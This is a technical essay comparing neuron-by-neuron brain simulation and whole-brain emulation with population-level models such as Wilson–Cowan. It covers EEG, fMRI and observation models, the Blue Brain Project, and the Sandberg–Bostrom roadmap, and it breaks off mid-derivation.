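# Neuron-by-Neuron Brain Models, Large-Scale Brain Activity and Whole-Brain Emulation

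## Neurons, populations and the signals of the whole brain

Neuroscientists disagree about how to model the activity of a whole brain. Some want a very large network of individual neurons, each with its own state and connections. Others think this takes too many resources and explains too little, and they prefer to model waves or the average activity of neuron populations, or to combine several scales in one model.

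### From synapse to whole brain

A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends out spikes, voltage pulses lasting about a millisecond or less, along a longer fibre called the axon. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, an arriving spike releases a chemical that raises (excitation) or lowers (inhibition) the receiving cell's voltage. These voltage changes, called postsynaptic potentials, are much smaller than spikes and last much longer.

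The standard estimate for the human brain is about 86 billion neurons, but it is based on little data. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to one study of four male brains and calculated that a sample this small only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five female brains and got an average of 67 billion. Lent, who heads that group, still defends the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), and responds to criticism of the sample size by noting that post-mortem work is difficult.

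For a modeller, an error of a quarter in the neuron count hardly matters. The synapse count is larger and less certain. Scientific American gives some 100 trillion, while *The Human Connectome* (Sporns, Tononi and Kötter, 2005) uses a figure ten times higher. A rough calculation supports the lower figure. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives an average of 40,000 neurons and 300 million synapses per cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which is 7,500 synapses per neuron. Multiplying that by the 16 billion cortical neurons given in *The uniqueness of the human brain* yields 120 trillion synapses for the cortex alone, so 100 trillion is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

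Cortical neurons form microcircuits, local networks of some thousands of cells that typically lie under less than about one square millimetre of cortical surface. About two-thirds of the cells are pyramidal neurons, which excite their targets, and most of the others inhibit theirs. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) describes a basic circuit, with weak external input and strong internal connections, that seems to recur in every cortical area examined so far. Even in the layers where sensory input arrives, fewer than 10 to 20% of the synapses on pyramidal cells carry that input. Nearly all the rest come from other cortical pyramidal cells.

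The next level up from the microcircuit is the region, such as the primary visual cortex, and long axons join regions into a whole-brain network. A connectome is a map of connections, either between neurons or between regions. A neuron-level connectome exists for the fruit fly, with 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The largest human sample mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Region-level human connectomes cover the whole brain, but researchers infer the likely direction of fibres from MRI measurements of water movement, in volumes that may each hold tens of thousands of axons. Anyone who builds a neuron-level model of the human brain today therefore has to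 use statistical rules to fill in the individual connections.

### What a model neuron computes

The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron ignores the shape of the cell and nearly all of its chemistry. It has one variable, the voltage $V$ across the cell's membrane:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I$$

Here $I$ is the current arriving from synapses, $R$ is the membrane's resistance, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the cell's voltage when undisturbed, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to that value. The model also includes a rule that when $V$ reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, resets $V$, and delivers a pulse of current to each neuron downstream. *Computational Models in Electroencephalography* (Glomb, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) uses two such equations to describe a minimal network in which a pyramidal cell excites an inhibitory neuron, whose spikes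 then push the pyramidal cell's voltage back down.

Under a steady input the voltage climbs towards $V_{\text{rest}} + RI$. If that level lies below the threshold, the neuron never fires. If it lies above, and the voltage resets to rest after each spike, the time between spikes is

$$T = \tau \ln \frac{RI}{RI - \theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the distance from rest to threshold. Take $\tau$ = 20 milliseconds and $\theta$ = 15 millivolts. An input worth 14 millivolts produces silence, 16 produces about 18 spikes a second, and 20 produces about 36. This kink is a large part of what makes averaging neurons difficult. Two neurons with inputs of 10 and 20 millivolts fire 18 times a second on average, while a single neuron with the average input of 15 does not fire at all.

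The LIF model imposes spikes by rule, whereas the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 generate them by tracking the membrane channels that let sodium and potassium through and that open and close as the voltage changes. Compartmental models also divide the dendrites into segments, each with its own voltage, so that a synapse's effect depends on its location and on the activity of nearby synapses. In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) regard detailed neuron models as indispensable for questions about spike timing or how dendrites combine their inputs, but poorly suited to repeated fitting or to trying many parameter settings.

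### What EEG, MEG and fMRI measure

No method records every neuron in a human brain. Methods that cover the whole head without surgery all measure signals summed over large numbers of cells.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce outside the head. Both mostly pick up postsynaptic currents in the dendrites of pyramidal cells and largely miss spikes, even though a spike is far larger than a postsynaptic potential. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* explains that a spike lasts only about 0.3 milliseconds, so the spikes of neighbouring cells rarely coincide, whereas postsynaptic potentials last 10 to 20 milliseconds and overlap. Pyramidal cells also stand side by side at right angles to the cortical surface,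 so their fields add up, while the fields of cells pointing in all directions would cancel.

A single neuron contributes almost nothing to an EEG or MEG signal. *Correlates of a single cortical action potential in the epidural EEG* estimates that one spike adds 0.2 to 0.7 nanovolts to the human scalp EEG, against about 300 nanovolts of measurement noise. Hari and Parkkonen (2015) write in *The brain timewise* that a measurable MEG signal requires tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons to be active together. *A Multimodal Perspective on the Composition of Cortical Oscillations* puts the number at 50,000 neurons, or perhaps as few as 10,000.

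Synchrony matters more than the number of cells. The summed signal of synchronous cells grows in proportion to their number, but the signal of cells with unrelated timing grows only as the square root, so matching 50,000 synchronous cells would take about 2.5 billion independent ones. EEG and MEG therefore weight synchronous activity heavily, and a small synchronous group can mask a much larger population doing something else. EEG also has limited spatial resolution, which *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* puts at 10 to 20 millimetres. At the density given above, a patch of cortex 10 millimetres square and 2.5 millimetres thick holds some ten million neurons.

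Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygenation. When neurons in one spot become more active, the supply of oxygenated blood rises by more than the tissue uses, which produces the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The signal is slow, peaking about four to five seconds after the neural event according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. The image consists of cubes called voxels, and a voxel three millimetres wide contains about a million cortical neurons and eight billion synapses.

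Logothetis argues that it is often wrong to interpret a bright fMRI voxel as a million neurons firing more. In monkeys, simultaneous recordings of BOLD and electrical activity showed that the BOLD response followed the input to an area and the processing within it more closely than the spikes of its pyramidal cells. In some cases the spikes had stopped entirely, but the stimulus still drove the local electrical field and the BOLD response continued undiminished. Excitation and inhibition can also rise together, which raises the BOLD signal without changing the area's output.

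### Why a model needs an observation step

A model produces voltages, spikes or average firing rates, none of which a scanner records. To compare the model's output with a scan, a modeller needs a second model, called the observation model, that turns the simulated activity into the signal an instrument would have recorded.

For fMRI the usual choice is the Balloon–Windkessel model, which treats the small veins as a balloon that swells as blood flows in. In the form that *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling via Student-t Parametric Empirical Bayes* (2026) sets out, neural activity $z$ drives a signal $s$ that widens the vessels, which changes the inflow $f$, the blood volume $v$ and the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin $q$, the last three measured relative to rest:

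$$\dot s = z - \kappa s - \gamma (f-1), \qquad \dot f = s$$

$$\tau_b\, \dot v = f - v^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \tau_b\, \dot q = \frac{f\,[1-(1-\rho)^{1/f}]}{\rho} - q\, v^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

The constants $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ control how the flow returns to normal, $\tau_b$ is the time blood takes to pass through, $\alpha$ sets the stiffness of the balloon, and $\rho$ is the share of oxygen that the tissue extracts at rest. A final formula converts $q$ and $v$ into the predicted BOLD signal. With typical values ($\rho$ = 0.34, $\alpha$ = 0.32), a sustained 50% increase in flow lowers deoxygenated haemoglobin by about 19%, and a 100% increase lowers it by about 31%, well under twice as much. The equations also delay and smooth their input, so differences of a few milliseconds in spike timing have almost no effect on the predicted signal.

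Both sides of the dispute use this step. *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling* applies it to a model with a few variables per region, and *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) applies it voxel by voxel to a neuron-level model. Very different patterns of spikes can produce nearly the same BOLD curve, so a good match to BOLD is weaker evidence for a neuron-level model than it may look. The modeller must also choose what to use as $z$, and if Logothetis is right, synaptic activity is a better choice than firing rate.

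The EEG signal comes from current entering a cell at one place and leaving at another. An LIF neuron has no extent in space, so it can't produce the electric field that this creates. Glomb and colleagues report that most microcircuit models use a substitute, such as the average firing rate or the average voltage of the cell bodies, so modellers cannot always compare the output with real EEG. The variables in population models are closer in scale to the recordings, but Bossard and colleagues point out that nobody observes them directly either.

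### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining replaces many small-scale variables with a few averaged ones. Gas pressure is the textbook example of its success. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, which collide with one another and with the walls of their container. Pressure is the average force per unit area that the molecules exert on the walls. An engineer can predict how it changes when a piston halves the volume at constant temperature without knowing any molecule's position, because pressure times volume stays constant.

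This works for two reasons. First, independent fluctuations cancel, so the relative error of an average over $N$ molecules shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and is far too small to notice in a litre of air. Second, the averaged quantities obey their own law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to individual molecules.

Neither condition is guaranteed in a brain. Neurons in a circuit share inputs and drive one another, so their fluctuations are correlated. If the average correlation between pairs is $c$, adding neurons reduces the spread of the population average only to about $\sqrt{c}$ times the spread of a single neuron. With a correlation of only 0.01, averaging a million neurons reduces the fluctuations no more than averaging a hundred independent ones. The second condition is an empirical matter, because population models propose laws for quantities such as the mean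 firing rate, and those laws may or may not hold.

Bossard and colleagues describe the move from neurons to averages as a change in what the model is meant to reproduce. A model can reproduce a population's average activity and variability while getting every individual spike wrong, and modelling neurons in detail does not guarantee accurate population behaviour. Logothetis went further and wrote that studying interactions between brain systems neuron by neuron "would probably make little sense, even if it were technically feasible".

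### Simulation, emulation and algorithm

Zanichelli and colleagues use the distinction between simulation and emulation from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 whole-brain emulation roadmap. Both match a system's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably fabricate an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

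Read literally, the phrase "at a chosen level of detail" would let a population model count as an emulation of population dynamics. Zanichelli and colleagues largely rule this out for whole brains by requiring a "whole-brain" model to include at least 90% of the neurons in the original. They treat accuracy separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate.

The phrase "the algorithm of the brain" needs similar care. Around 1980 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out that procedure. In Marr's scheme, the algorithm is the procedure. A child with a pencil and an electronic till both add prices, but the child works in tens and carries digits, while the till works in binary. An engineer could implement the till's procedure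 with gears instead of silicon.

Infinitely many procedures compute the same sum, so knowing what a system computes does not tell us which procedure it uses. Networks of neuron-like units can in principle carry out any procedure, so a proof that neurons could run some algorithm is no evidence that they do. A perfect copy of the brain's hardware would run the same procedure as the brain, but making the copy would not tell us what that procedure is. The hypothesis of cortical uniformity holds that all areas of the cortex do much the same thing to different inputs. This is a claim about procedure, and similar-looking tissue across the cortex cannot establish it alone.

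## The case for modelling every neuron

Supporters of neuron-level models see an advantage in the fact that one could copy a brain without learning what procedure it runs. The procedure may be very hard to find, but scientists can study the parts one at a time. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out this view at length.

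### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation needs a database describing the brain's parts, including the shape of every neuron and the location, size and type of every synapse. It also needs local rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. A computer that repeatedly applies the rules to the database should then produce the activity of the whole brain, even if nobody can explain that activity.

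Suppose, for example, that synchronised oscillations help the brain bind separate features into a single concept. If the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a model that reproduces those properties accurately will also produce the oscillations, even if the modeller doesn't know about binding.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that some understanding is necessary. Researchers need theories to decide which data matter, and some knowledge of large-scale activity and behaviour to tell whether an emulation works. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic about uploading a brain that nobody has reverse-engineered.

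How much detail a model needs also depends on what counts as success. The roadmap's weakest standard for a working emulation requires only activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A stronger one requires the full range of human behaviour and learning. An individual emulation must resemble one particular brain more than any other, and keep most of that brain's memories and skills. The case for modelling every neuron is strongest for this last standard, because long-term memory depends on changes in the strength of particular synapses. A model that averages over a million synapses loses the memory, even if it reproduces the rhythms of sleep well.

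### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap uses a series of levels that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds detail to the one before.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, and the links between them |
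| 3 | Analog network population model | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
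| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins combine |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Population models belong at level 3, networks of LIF neurons at level 4 and compartmental models at level 5. Finer levels require far more computing power and data, but less understanding of what each brain region computes, which nobody can fully explain. A model of molecules can rely instead on what physicists know about how molecules move.

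In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that emulation would require level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that an early emulation might need elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another, and that capturing everything ion channels and chemical signals contribute probably required level 6 or finer. These were guesses by a small group of invited experts, who put the LIF neuron at the coarse end of what might work.

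The plan assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level below which a simpler description can replace the details without changing what happens above. Computers have such a level, since a programmer can predict the result of a logic operation without tracking electric currents. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, predicting the large eddies requires simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if the brain has no such level, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

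Scale separation makes coarse-graining possible. An LIF model replaces all the molecules in a cell with a single voltage, so its users already accept a great deal of averaging. They disagree with population modellers about where the averaging has to stop. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a cut-off at the minicolumn, a narrow column of roughly a hundred cortical neurons, but think a cut-off at the synapse is more likely. They also cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so a single cell can sometimes matter to behaviour.

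### Are cells easier to model than minds?

The economist Robin Hanson, who attended the Oxford workshop, compares two routes to human-level AI in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*. Ordinary AI has to find substitutes for nearly everything useful a brain does. Emulation only needs substitutes for what cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. It can ignore the machinery that lets a cell reproduce or defend itself. Emulation also needs brain scans and fast computers, but if cells are simpler to model, the scans can be less detailed and the computers smaller. Hanson concludes that the comparison mostly depends on whether a brain cell or a brain is easier to model.

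A brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains. A good substitute for a brain could still be simpler than a good substitute for a cell, if intelligence has a simple core that evolution missed and cells are hard to simplify. Hanson doubts this because people do a very wide range of tasks, and even if a simple system could do each one, doing them all might take a complex system. Also, in the parts of the brain that researchers have emulated, such as the early stages of sight and hearing, what the cells do for the brain looks fairly simple.

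Schons noted in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* in October 2025 that language models had surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks, while no brain model was fully accurate biologically. One might have expected emulation to be ahead if Hanson were right about the relative difficulty. But engineers trained language models on human text without first discovering the brain's algorithms, so their success is weak evidence about whether neuroscientists will find those algorithms before they learn to model cells.

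Hanson's argument also works only if scientists can model cells separately and then combine the models. Errors in the cell models must not grow into large errors in the model of the whole brain, and the cell models must not omit anything important.

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) provides experimental support for modelling cells separately. The team built a simulated piece of rat cortex from measurements on cells and synapses in slices of tissue. At first it produced synchronised bursts of activity about once a second, much as real slices do. Experimenters usually keep slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as the living brain, and calcium makes synapses more likely to release transmitter. When the team lowered the simulated calcium and adjusted each type of synapse to match, the bursts gave way to irregular,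 unsynchronised firing, as in an awake animal. They then lowered the calcium around real slices and saw the same change. The model built from separately measured parts had correctly predicted how the tissue would behave, but only after the team corrected for the calcium level in the dish.

Cells also influence each other outside synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single release is detectable up to 20 micrometres away. A modeller can add such effects as further local rules. This adds work but doesn't undermine the approach.

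The assumption about errors is shakier. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the emulation and the original fire at different times. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that the brain works despite its own noise. They argue that if the model's errors are smaller than that noise, the emulation will do something the original might have done.

This is a good answer for random errors, but not for errors in the same direction in every cell. The LIF neuron described earlier fires about 18 times a second on an input of 16 millivolts, just above its threshold of 15. If the modeller underestimates that input by 10%, the neuron never fires, and the same mistake throughout a network would silence every neuron like it. Markram and colleagues also found that a small change could have a large effect in their simulated cortex. Near the border between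 synchronised and unsynchronised activity, lowering the calcium concentration by about 0.15 millimolar sharply reduced the correlations between neurons.

Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimated which extra features an emulation would need. They thought it very likely to need short-term changes in synaptic strength, as well as undiscovered transmitters and ion channels. They thought it somewhat likely to need the diffusion of chemicals between cells and the growth of new neurons and connections, and said it might need glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). They thought it very unlikely to need quantum computation, which would be a profound obstacle.

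On these estimates, most of the omitted properties could be added with more work, but measuring them may be harder than simulating them. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor that active synapses use, and the two look alike in electron micrographs. A scan of the wiring alone could therefore record a working connection where there is none. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still called it an unresolved question which biological details an emulation needs.

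### The minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless propose a minimum standard called a "minimal brain emulation". They grade models from pure simulation to emulation on seven scales: the share of neurons covered, wiring, cell types, plasticity, neuron models, neuromodulation and timing. At the emulation end, a model has an accurate connectome with verified synapses, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, several interacting neuromodulators (chemicals that change how circuits respond) and microsecond time resolution. Point neurons such as the LIF model rank one step lower, as does timing only fine enough for spikes. Schons, who led that report, gives a similar list, including a virtual body, as the lower bar for a "biologically faithful" emulation.

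A simulation with as many neurons as the human brain still meets neither standard if it generates its synapses from statistical rules.

EEG and fMRI are of little use for building a model that meets these standards. Zanichelli and colleagues want recordings of activity to set the parameters that cannot be read from a wiring diagram and to check the finished model. Neither EEG nor fMRI can distinguish individual neurons or single spikes, so neither can show whether a particular model cell behaves correctly. This limitation is serious for copying a brain but matters much less for explaining an EEG rhythm.

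Rejecting these methods also leaves the problem of how to check a neuron-level model of the human brain, since nobody can currently do so neuron by neuron. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of this kind in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

### Description and mechanism

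Teams that build large simulations also complain that population models describe brain activity without reproducing its causes. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) present a simulation with 86 billion spiking neurons in *CerebroSim*. They call neural mass models, which summarise a population with a few averages, "descriptive models rather than executable simulators". In their view, such models capture correlations but often lack anatomical detail and mechanisms such as spikes and synaptic plasticity, the lasting changes in connections that underlie learning.

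The cortex has many types of neuron, joined by synapses that differ in strength, timing and position on the cell. Markram and colleagues write that models that leave out this detail have not been able to explain what it is for.

Neural mass models also consist of equations that a computer can run, so being executable does not set neuron-level models apart. A stronger argument for neuron-level models is that they let researchers directly test what happens when one type of cell stops working. Markram and colleagues silenced different types of inhibitory neuron in their simulated cortex and found that basket cells, which target the cell bodies of other neurons, did the most to prevent synchronised activity. To run the same test in a population model that lumps all inhibitory cells together, a researcher would first have to work out how losing the basket cells changes the average.

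But a model with more neurons does not necessarily have a more realistic mechanism. The cells in Feng and colleagues' model communicate through spikes, as real neurons do, but its individual connections are not measured from a real brain. They derived the model from MRI scans, which cannot show individual synapses, and their program regenerates synapses by rule during the run to save memory.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

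The longest test of the bottom-up approach was the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded and led at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It began in 2005 and aimed to build the first biologically detailed simulations of the mouse brain. Markram then founded the more ambitious Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate the human brain on a computer, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Henry Markram*. The European Commission selected the project in January 2013, with a grant of more than €1 billion over ten years.

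In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission, in which they criticised the project's approach as too narrow and warned of a significant risk that the project would miss its goals.

Markram and colleagues published their model of rat cortex the following year. It represents about 0.3 cubic millimetres of the area that processes touch in two-week-old rats, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons but could digitally reconstruct the shapes of only 1,009, so they filled the volume with varied copies of those. According to EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015), an algorithm placed the synapses by finding over 600 million points where the branches of neurons touched, then applying five biological rules to discard all but 37 million.

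The model reproduced several findings from living animals without being adjusted to fit them. In a simulated touch of a single whisker, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells generally fired first, as in real rats, although too few cells reduced their firing. Trios of neurons fired in precisely timed sequences, and some neurons followed the activity of the population closely while others fired largely independently of it. The model did not reproduce UP and DOWN states, in which the cortex alternates between activity and near silence. It also left out glia, neuromodulation and plasticity, so it could not learn.

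The team did not tune the cells to fit the results, but they did have to choose the right operating conditions. They ran all these comparisons near the border between synchronised and unsynchronised activity, and when they lowered the calcium to move the network away from that border, the timed sequences disappeared.

A later Blue Brain model, described by Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, has 4.2 million neurons. Its builders set each parameter at the level where they have measurements. Once a synapse matches recordings from pairs of cells, for instance, they do not change it to improve the network's behaviour. That leaves ten free parameters for the network's activity, all for input from brain areas outside the model. The team recreated five laboratory experiments with a single set of parameters. They had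 used two of the five for calibration, so only three were independent tests, but the results are still a serious answer to the worry that such a large model could fit anything.

The wiring is less certain. The companion paper, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, reports that the shapes and positions of neurons were enough to predict the targets of one class of inhibitory cell, but not the targets of two other classes.

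The Human Brain Project ended in 2023. According to Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion*, it produced over 3,000 publications, more than 160 digital tools and a shared research platform called EBRAINS. These may well be useful, but they are not the simulated human brain that the project originally planned.

Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Markram, in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, put its funding at 330 million Swiss francs and its staff over the years at about 1,100. In *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the project declared its mission accomplished because its software could now reconstruct mouse brain tissue semi-automatically, but acknowledged that its models represent average tissue, not exact copies of a specific brain. The achievements it listed were mostly methods and software, and did not include a successful comparison between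 a whole simulated mouse brain and a real one. A foundation now offers the tools to other researchers.

Schons concedes that several of Blue Brain's original goals "proved harder to reach than expected", but argues that the situation has changed since 2005. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of insect brains and much richer data from many animals. Isbister and colleagues add that a model combining so many kinds of data will always lag behind the latest findings, and that the remedy is to publish it and let others improve it.

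Critics can reply that the worm *C. elegans* has had a wiring diagram since 1986 and still has no convincing digital copy. The Allen Institute, an American research organisation that builds neuron-level models of mouse cortex, nevertheless wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain is a matter of "when, not if", though probably a few decades away. It also reported an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. If those emulations do not exist by the mid-2030s, despite complete wiring diagrams and recordings from most of the fish's neurons, it will be much harder to blame a lack of data.

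## The case for modelling populations instead of neurons

If working emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish appear by the mid-2030s, they will show that a nervous system can be copied, but they may not explain why a whole brain produces a particular rhythm or why a seizure spreads. Supporters of population models think an explanation should use variables of about the same scale as the thing it explains. For signals such as EEG, MEG and fMRI, that means averages over many neurons.

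### Freeman's argument

The neurophysiologist Walter Freeman gave an early version of this view in *Waves, Pulses, and the Theory of Neural Masses* (1972). He pointed out that a mass of gas has a temperature and pressure but a single molecule does not. He argued that neurons also acquire collective properties when they interact strongly and in large enough numbers, and that these properties need concepts of their own. He regarded EEG waves as a useful side effect of those properties, much as the winds in a storm are a visible effect of changes in temperature and pressure.

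Freeman proposed choosing between modelling individual neurons and modelling the mass by how strongly neurons influence each other at a given moment. This influence may be much weaker than the anatomy suggests. For example, a synapse has no effect on a neuron that has just fired and can't yet fire again. If a few selected synapses carry most of the influence during some behaviour, he thought a modeller should describe a network of individual neurons. If influence passes across most of the connections, he thought the network description was an illusion and the mass was the right unit.

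This is a good test because either result is possible. In Houweling and Brecht's experiment, mentioned earlier, stimulating one cell influenced a sensory decision, so averages would have missed something. The gas comparison is weaker than it looks because a gas has a pressure even if its molecules hardly interact, whereas Freeman's collective properties arise only from feedback among the neurons in a mass.

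Kulkarni and Bassett (2024), in *Towards principles of brain network organization and function*, make a similar comparison with sound waves, which a physicist can predict without knowing the shape of the molecules. They add that statistical physics usually deals with simple, well-understood parts, and neurons are neither. But detailed models have their own problem, degeneracy, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same activity. Even for *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, a model that includes the known ion channels can have over a hundred parameters.

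### The Wilson–Cowan equations

In the same year as Freeman's essay, Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan published the best-known population model in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Interactions in Localized Populations of Model Neurons* (1972). It describes a small patch of tissue whose cells are densely and randomly connected. Its two variables are $E$, the proportion of excitatory cells that fire per unit of time, and $I$, the same proportion for inhibitory cells. Zero represents the low background activity of resting tissue, so both variables can be slightly negative.

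The first ingredient is the average input to an excitatory cell:

$$x = c_1 E - c_2 I + P$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the strengths of the connections from excitatory and inhibitory cells, and $P$ is input from outside the patch. The second ingredient is the share of cells that this input pushes over their threshold. A single cell has a sharp threshold, but cells differ, so the share rises along an S-shaped curve. Wilson and Cowan used

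$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(x-\theta)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{a\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is the input at which the curve is steepest and $a$ sets how steep it is. The second fraction shifts the curve down so that no input gives no response.

Cells that have just fired cannot respond, so the model multiplies $S$ by the share of cells still available, $k_e - r_e E$, where $k_e$ is the highest value $S$ can reach and $r_e$ reflects the recovery time after a spike. Finally, activity fades with a time constant $\tau_e$ unless input sustains it. With the same steps for the inhibitory cells, which have their own outside input $Q$, the model is

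$$\tau_e \frac{dE}{dt} = -E + (k_e - r_e E)\, S_e(c_1 E - c_2 I + P)$$

$$\tau_i \frac{dI}{dt} = -I + (k_i - r_i I)\, S_i(c_3 E - c_4 I + Q)$$

Wilson and Cowan also averaged over a few milliseconds to get equations this simple. The averaging removes a fast, fading oscillation that depends almost entirely on the recovery time. They argued that it cannot carry information about a stimulus.

### Steady states, switching and oscillation

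A steady state is a pair of values at which both right-hand sides are zero. One of Wilson and Cowan's examples ($c_1$ = 12, $c_2$ = 4, $c_3$ = 13, $c_4$ = 11, and no outside input) has three, with $E$ at 0, about 0.19 and about 0.44. The lowest and highest are stable, but the middle one is unstable. A population slightly below it falls back to rest, while one slightly above it climbs to the high state because the excitatory cells excite each other faster than the inhibitory cells can restrain them.

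If the outside input $P$ now rises slowly, the resting state disappears at about 0.30 and activity jumps to the high branch. If $P$ then returns to zero, activity stays high and drops back only when $P$ falls below about −0.40. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Wilson and Cowan suggested it as a basis for short-term memory, since a brief stimulus leaves a lasting trace. The stimulus must be strong and long enough to do this, which protects the memory from noise.

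Stronger feedback between the two populations can produce a lasting rhythm. Excitatory activity rises and excites the inhibitory cells, which then suppress it. With less excitation, the inhibitory cells become less active too, so the excitatory cells recover and the cycle repeats. For this to continue indefinitely, the model must have only one steady state, and that state must be unstable. In Wilson and Cowan's example, the rhythm appears once the input $P$ passes a threshold, speeds up as $P$ increases, and stops when $P$ is so strong that activity saturates.

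Wilson and Cowan compared their model's behaviour with recordings from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, in monkeys whose wrists were held at different fixed angles. The neurons fired rhythmically, and both their average rate and the frequency of the rhythm rose with the angle, as the model predicts for a stronger input. The match was only qualitative. The model also matched the way the brain's response fades after a brief stimulus, but Wilson and Cowan warned against taking this too seriously, because it is easy to design a system whose response fades in this way.

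They also proved that any population in their model that oscillates under some inputs must show hysteresis under others. An experimenter could in principle test this in real tissue, but would need to control the inputs to the excitatory and inhibitory cells separately.

### An exact reduction

Wilson and Cowan argued for their equations on general grounds and did not derive them from a particular network of spiking neurons, so nobody could say exactly when the equations and such a network would agree. *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons* (Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin, 2015) derives population equations that match a spiking network exactly, under stated assumptions.

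Their model neuron is the quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage follows

$$\frac{dV_j}{dt} = V_j^2 + \eta_j + J r + I$$

where $\eta_j$ is a constant input that differs from neuron to neuron, $J$ is the strength of the connections, $r$ is the average firing rate of the whole population, and $I$ is now an outside current that every neuron receives. Because of the squared term, a rising voltage accelerates and reaches infinity in a finite time. That counts as a spike, and the voltage restarts from minus infinity. Near the threshold, many more realistic neuron models behave in this way.

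The derivation starts with all the neurons that share one value of $\eta$. Montbrió and colleagues assumed that their voltages spread out in a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Its centre $y$ is the group's average voltage. Its half-width $x$ gives the firing rate, because the number of neurons passing through infinity per unit of time works out as $x/\pi$. Putting this shape into the equation that conserves the number of neurons turns a problem about a whole distribution into one about a single complex number, $w = x + iy$:

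$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial t} = i\,[\eta + Jr - w^2 + I]$$

There is still one such equation for every value of $\eta$. If the inputs $\eta_j$ also follow a Lorentzian, with centre $\bar\eta$ and half-width $\Delta$, the average over the population equals the value of $w$ at a single point, $\eta = \bar\eta - i\Delta$. Substituting $w = \pi r + iv$ there and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

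$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{\Delta}{\pi} + 2rv$$

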